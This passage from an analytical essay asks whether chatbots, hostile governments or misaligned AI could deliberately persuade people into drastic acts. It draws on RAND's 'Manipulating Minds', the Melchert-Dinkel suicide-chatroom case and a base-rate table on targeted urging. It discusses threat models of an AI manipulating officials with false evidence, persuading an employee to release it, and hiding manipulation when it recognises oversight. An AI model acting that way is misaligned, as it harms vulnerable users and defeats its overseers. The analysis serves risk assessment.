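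GPT-5.4's results in *DelusionEval* suggest that training has since narrowed the gap. But if a change of model can produce a more than sevenfold drop in how often a chatbot encourages harm, that rate depends heavily on the developer's choices, and a developer with worse intentions could presumably raise it.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* challenges the focus on drastic acts by arguing that a powerful AI that was trying hard could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", such as distrusting a longtime adviser after seeing false evidence against them. According to the essay, an AI probably couldn't convince people that 1 + 1 = 3, and probably wouldn't need to. A government minister who dismissed an honest adviser would have done nothing drastic by the definition used here, but the effect could be large.

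In experiments on ordinary users, chatbots got more people to sign petitions, but covert argument barely changed political opinions. A minister can also ask the adviser for an explanation or show the evidence to someone else. Current experiments therefore neither confirm nor rule out the essay's prediction about "most people".

Both sides can also cite the same rate. A yearly risk of one in a million is reassuring to an individual user, but across a billion users it means 1,000 people a year. That would be a serious harm to their families and to public health. It is a weaker reason to worry about an AI gaining power, because those people would be scattered across the world, often ill, and each following a different story.

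*What parasitic AI might tell us about LLMs persuasion*, a discussion of Adele Lopez's findings, includes a more worrying scenario in which an AI needs to persuade only one person. A participant predicts that a highly persuasive model inside a company will eventually convince an employee to release it. The rate among ordinary users is a poor guide to this risk. Employees know more about how models work, which may protect them, but they also spend far more time with the models and have greater access to them.

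### RAND on chatbots as a weapon

*Manipulating minds*, a 2025 study from the think tank RAND, considered whether a hostile government, or a future AI with goals of its own, could threaten national security by using chatbots to induce psychosis. Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer collected 49 documented cases and examined three kinds of scenario: accidental reinforcement of delusions, deliberate use as a weapon, and a severely misaligned artificial general intelligence (an AI with broadly human-level abilities whose goals conflict with people's).

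On accidental harm, *Manipulating Minds* supports the view that chatbots have little power over users. The most plausible scenarios are limited in scale, and the people affected are not concentrated in positions where they could damage national security. RAND is more worried about deliberate use, particularly to target individuals or groups whose impaired judgment could affect security work.

RAND also sees limits on deliberate use, according to Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*: turning beliefs into actions is hard, many people are unlikely to be susceptible, and leading AI companies would probably notice a foreign campaign quickly. Violence and deaths have occurred, but users more often stopped taking prescribed medication or withdrew from other people. Those acts can be disastrous for the user without helping an attacker.

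The last of these limits depends on who is persuading users. OpenAI has a reason to look for a foreign government's campaign on ChatGPT. It would be less likely to detect manipulation by its own model if the model could recognise when the company was checking, and a company directing the persuasion itself would have no reason to report it.

Still, the study collects expert judgments about scenarios and doesn't test whether targeting works. RAND calls the case evidence sparse and uneven. The 49 cases are presumably mostly accidental, so they can't show how much more effective a deliberate attempt would be. The study shows only interest and possibility, so Kiplinger goes further than the evidence allows when it predicts that adversaries such as China or Russia "will" use AI in this way.

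It isn't obvious whom an attacker could target, either. RAND found that most of the affected people had earlier mental health conditions or delusions, while Kiplinger reports that about half had earlier conditions. Both can be true if some people had earlier delusions but no diagnosis. Either way, selecting people by medical history would miss a substantial minority of those who are susceptible and include a great many who would never act on a chatbot's urging.

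### A man who looked for suicidal people

No experiment can test deliberately targeting people to persuade them to take drastic action, but one man did something similar without AI. William Melchert-Dinkel, a nurse from Minnesota, spent several years in online suicide chat rooms, posing as a depressed woman in her twenties. He told people that suicide was an acceptable choice, gave them information about methods and entered into suicide pacts he had no intention of keeping.

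By his own account, he encouraged dozens of people to kill themselves, and at least five did. Courts dealt with the deaths of Mark Drybrough, a 32-year-old IT technician from Coventry, in 2005 and Nadia Kajouji, an 18-year-old student in Ottawa, in 2008.

If "dozens" meant 50 people, five deaths would be 10%, and the two that went to court would be 4%. Even the lower figure is 40,000 times the estimated yearly rate for chatbot users. This looks like strong evidence that a persuader who chooses the right people can be far more effective than an undirected chatbot.

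Most of that gap, however, exists because people in the chat rooms were already thinking about suicide, while most chatbot users are asking about homework or dinner. If 4% of the 50 would have died during those years without him, two deaths would be expected, the same number that went to court. The death count alone can't show that he changed anything, for the same reason that a count of suicides among ChatGPT users can't. He may also have exaggerated the figure of five.

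The best evidence of Melchert-Dinkel's influence comes from a survivor. In 2006, Celia Blay, a retired schoolteacher in England, learned that a teenager in South America had made a suicide pact with someone she had met online, Melchert-Dinkel posing as a young nurse. Blay talked the girl out of it four hours before the planned time. He seems to have brought her very close to dying, or at least to have given her a date, and one person arguing against it was enough to stop her. This fits Alexander's view that other people are the main protection.

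Blay then spent months collecting evidence on several websites, but the local police declined to investigate. Melchert-Dinkel was still writing to people in 2008. A deliberate campaign through one chatbot service could be much easier to discover than one man using several false names, because the company has all of the conversations in one place, but the company would have to look for it.

Melchert-Dinkel differed from a chatbot in other ways too. The people he wrote to thought he was a fellow sufferer who would die with them. A program that users know to be a program can't easily make the same promise, although "Eliza" told the Belgian man that they would live together in paradise. A chatbot can also talk to millions of people at once, whereas Melchert-Dinkel reached dozens in four or five years.

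The courts had trouble separating encouragement from help. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court overturned his convictions because the state's ban on advising or encouraging suicide violated the right to free speech. Assisting a suicide remained a crime, and a lower court then convicted him of assisting Drybrough's suicide and attempting to assist Kajouji's. He spent 178 days in jail.

### How choosing people changes the result

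A deliberate persuader can raise two of the three factors in the rate without being more convincing. It can look for vulnerable users, and it can urge all of them instead of a few. A hypothetical population of one million users shows how each change would affect the rate.

Suppose that 1% of a million users, or 10,000 people, are susceptible to a particular urging, and that one in 100 of them would act if a chatbot urged them to, while nobody else would. An undirected chatbot happens to urge one in 100 of the susceptible people, or 100 people, and one of them acts. That matches the combined estimate of one in a million.

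| Whom the chatbot urges | People urged | People who act | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few susceptible users, by accident | 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Every susceptible user and nobody else | 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Everyone an imperfect test selects | 57,500 | 80 | 1 in 719 |

The imperfect test finds 80% of the susceptible users but wrongly selects 5% of the others, who are so numerous that they make up most of the people it selects.

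Perfect selection produces as many acts as urging everyone, with one hundredth of the attempts. Its advantage to a persuader is secrecy, since far fewer people would see the chatbot urging something alarming and report it. The number of acts rises from one to 100 only because the chatbot urges every susceptible person instead of one in 100 of them.

That hundredfold rise depends on how often the undirected chatbot already urges susceptible users to act, which nobody knows. If it urged one in ten of them, and one in 1,000 of those acted, the overall rate would still be one in a million, but a deliberate persuader would raise it only to 10 in a million. If it urged one in 1,000, and one in ten of those acted, the persuader would raise the same starting rate to 1,000 in a million. The cases and user numbers fit all three scenarios equally well, so they can't show whether deliberate urging would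 multiply the rate by 10, 100 or 1,000.

The share of susceptible people is just as uncertain. Masley's figure of one in 444 covers people prone to religious delusions, but Torres and Brooks had no known history of psychosis and may not have been among them. People's susceptibility also depends on what the chatbot urges them to do, and it can change within days, as it did for patients who had stopped sleeping.

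The calculation also assumes that people would do what the persuader wants as readily as they now do what a chatbot happens to urge. In most of the suicides, the user already had the idea, and the chatbot encouraged it. The persuader would usually need people to do things they hadn't thought of, at the right time and competently enough to be useful. If that made people ten times less likely to comply, the 100 acts would fall to 10. A persuader that adapted to each person over months might instead make them more likely to comply. No experiment has measured either effect for a drastic act.
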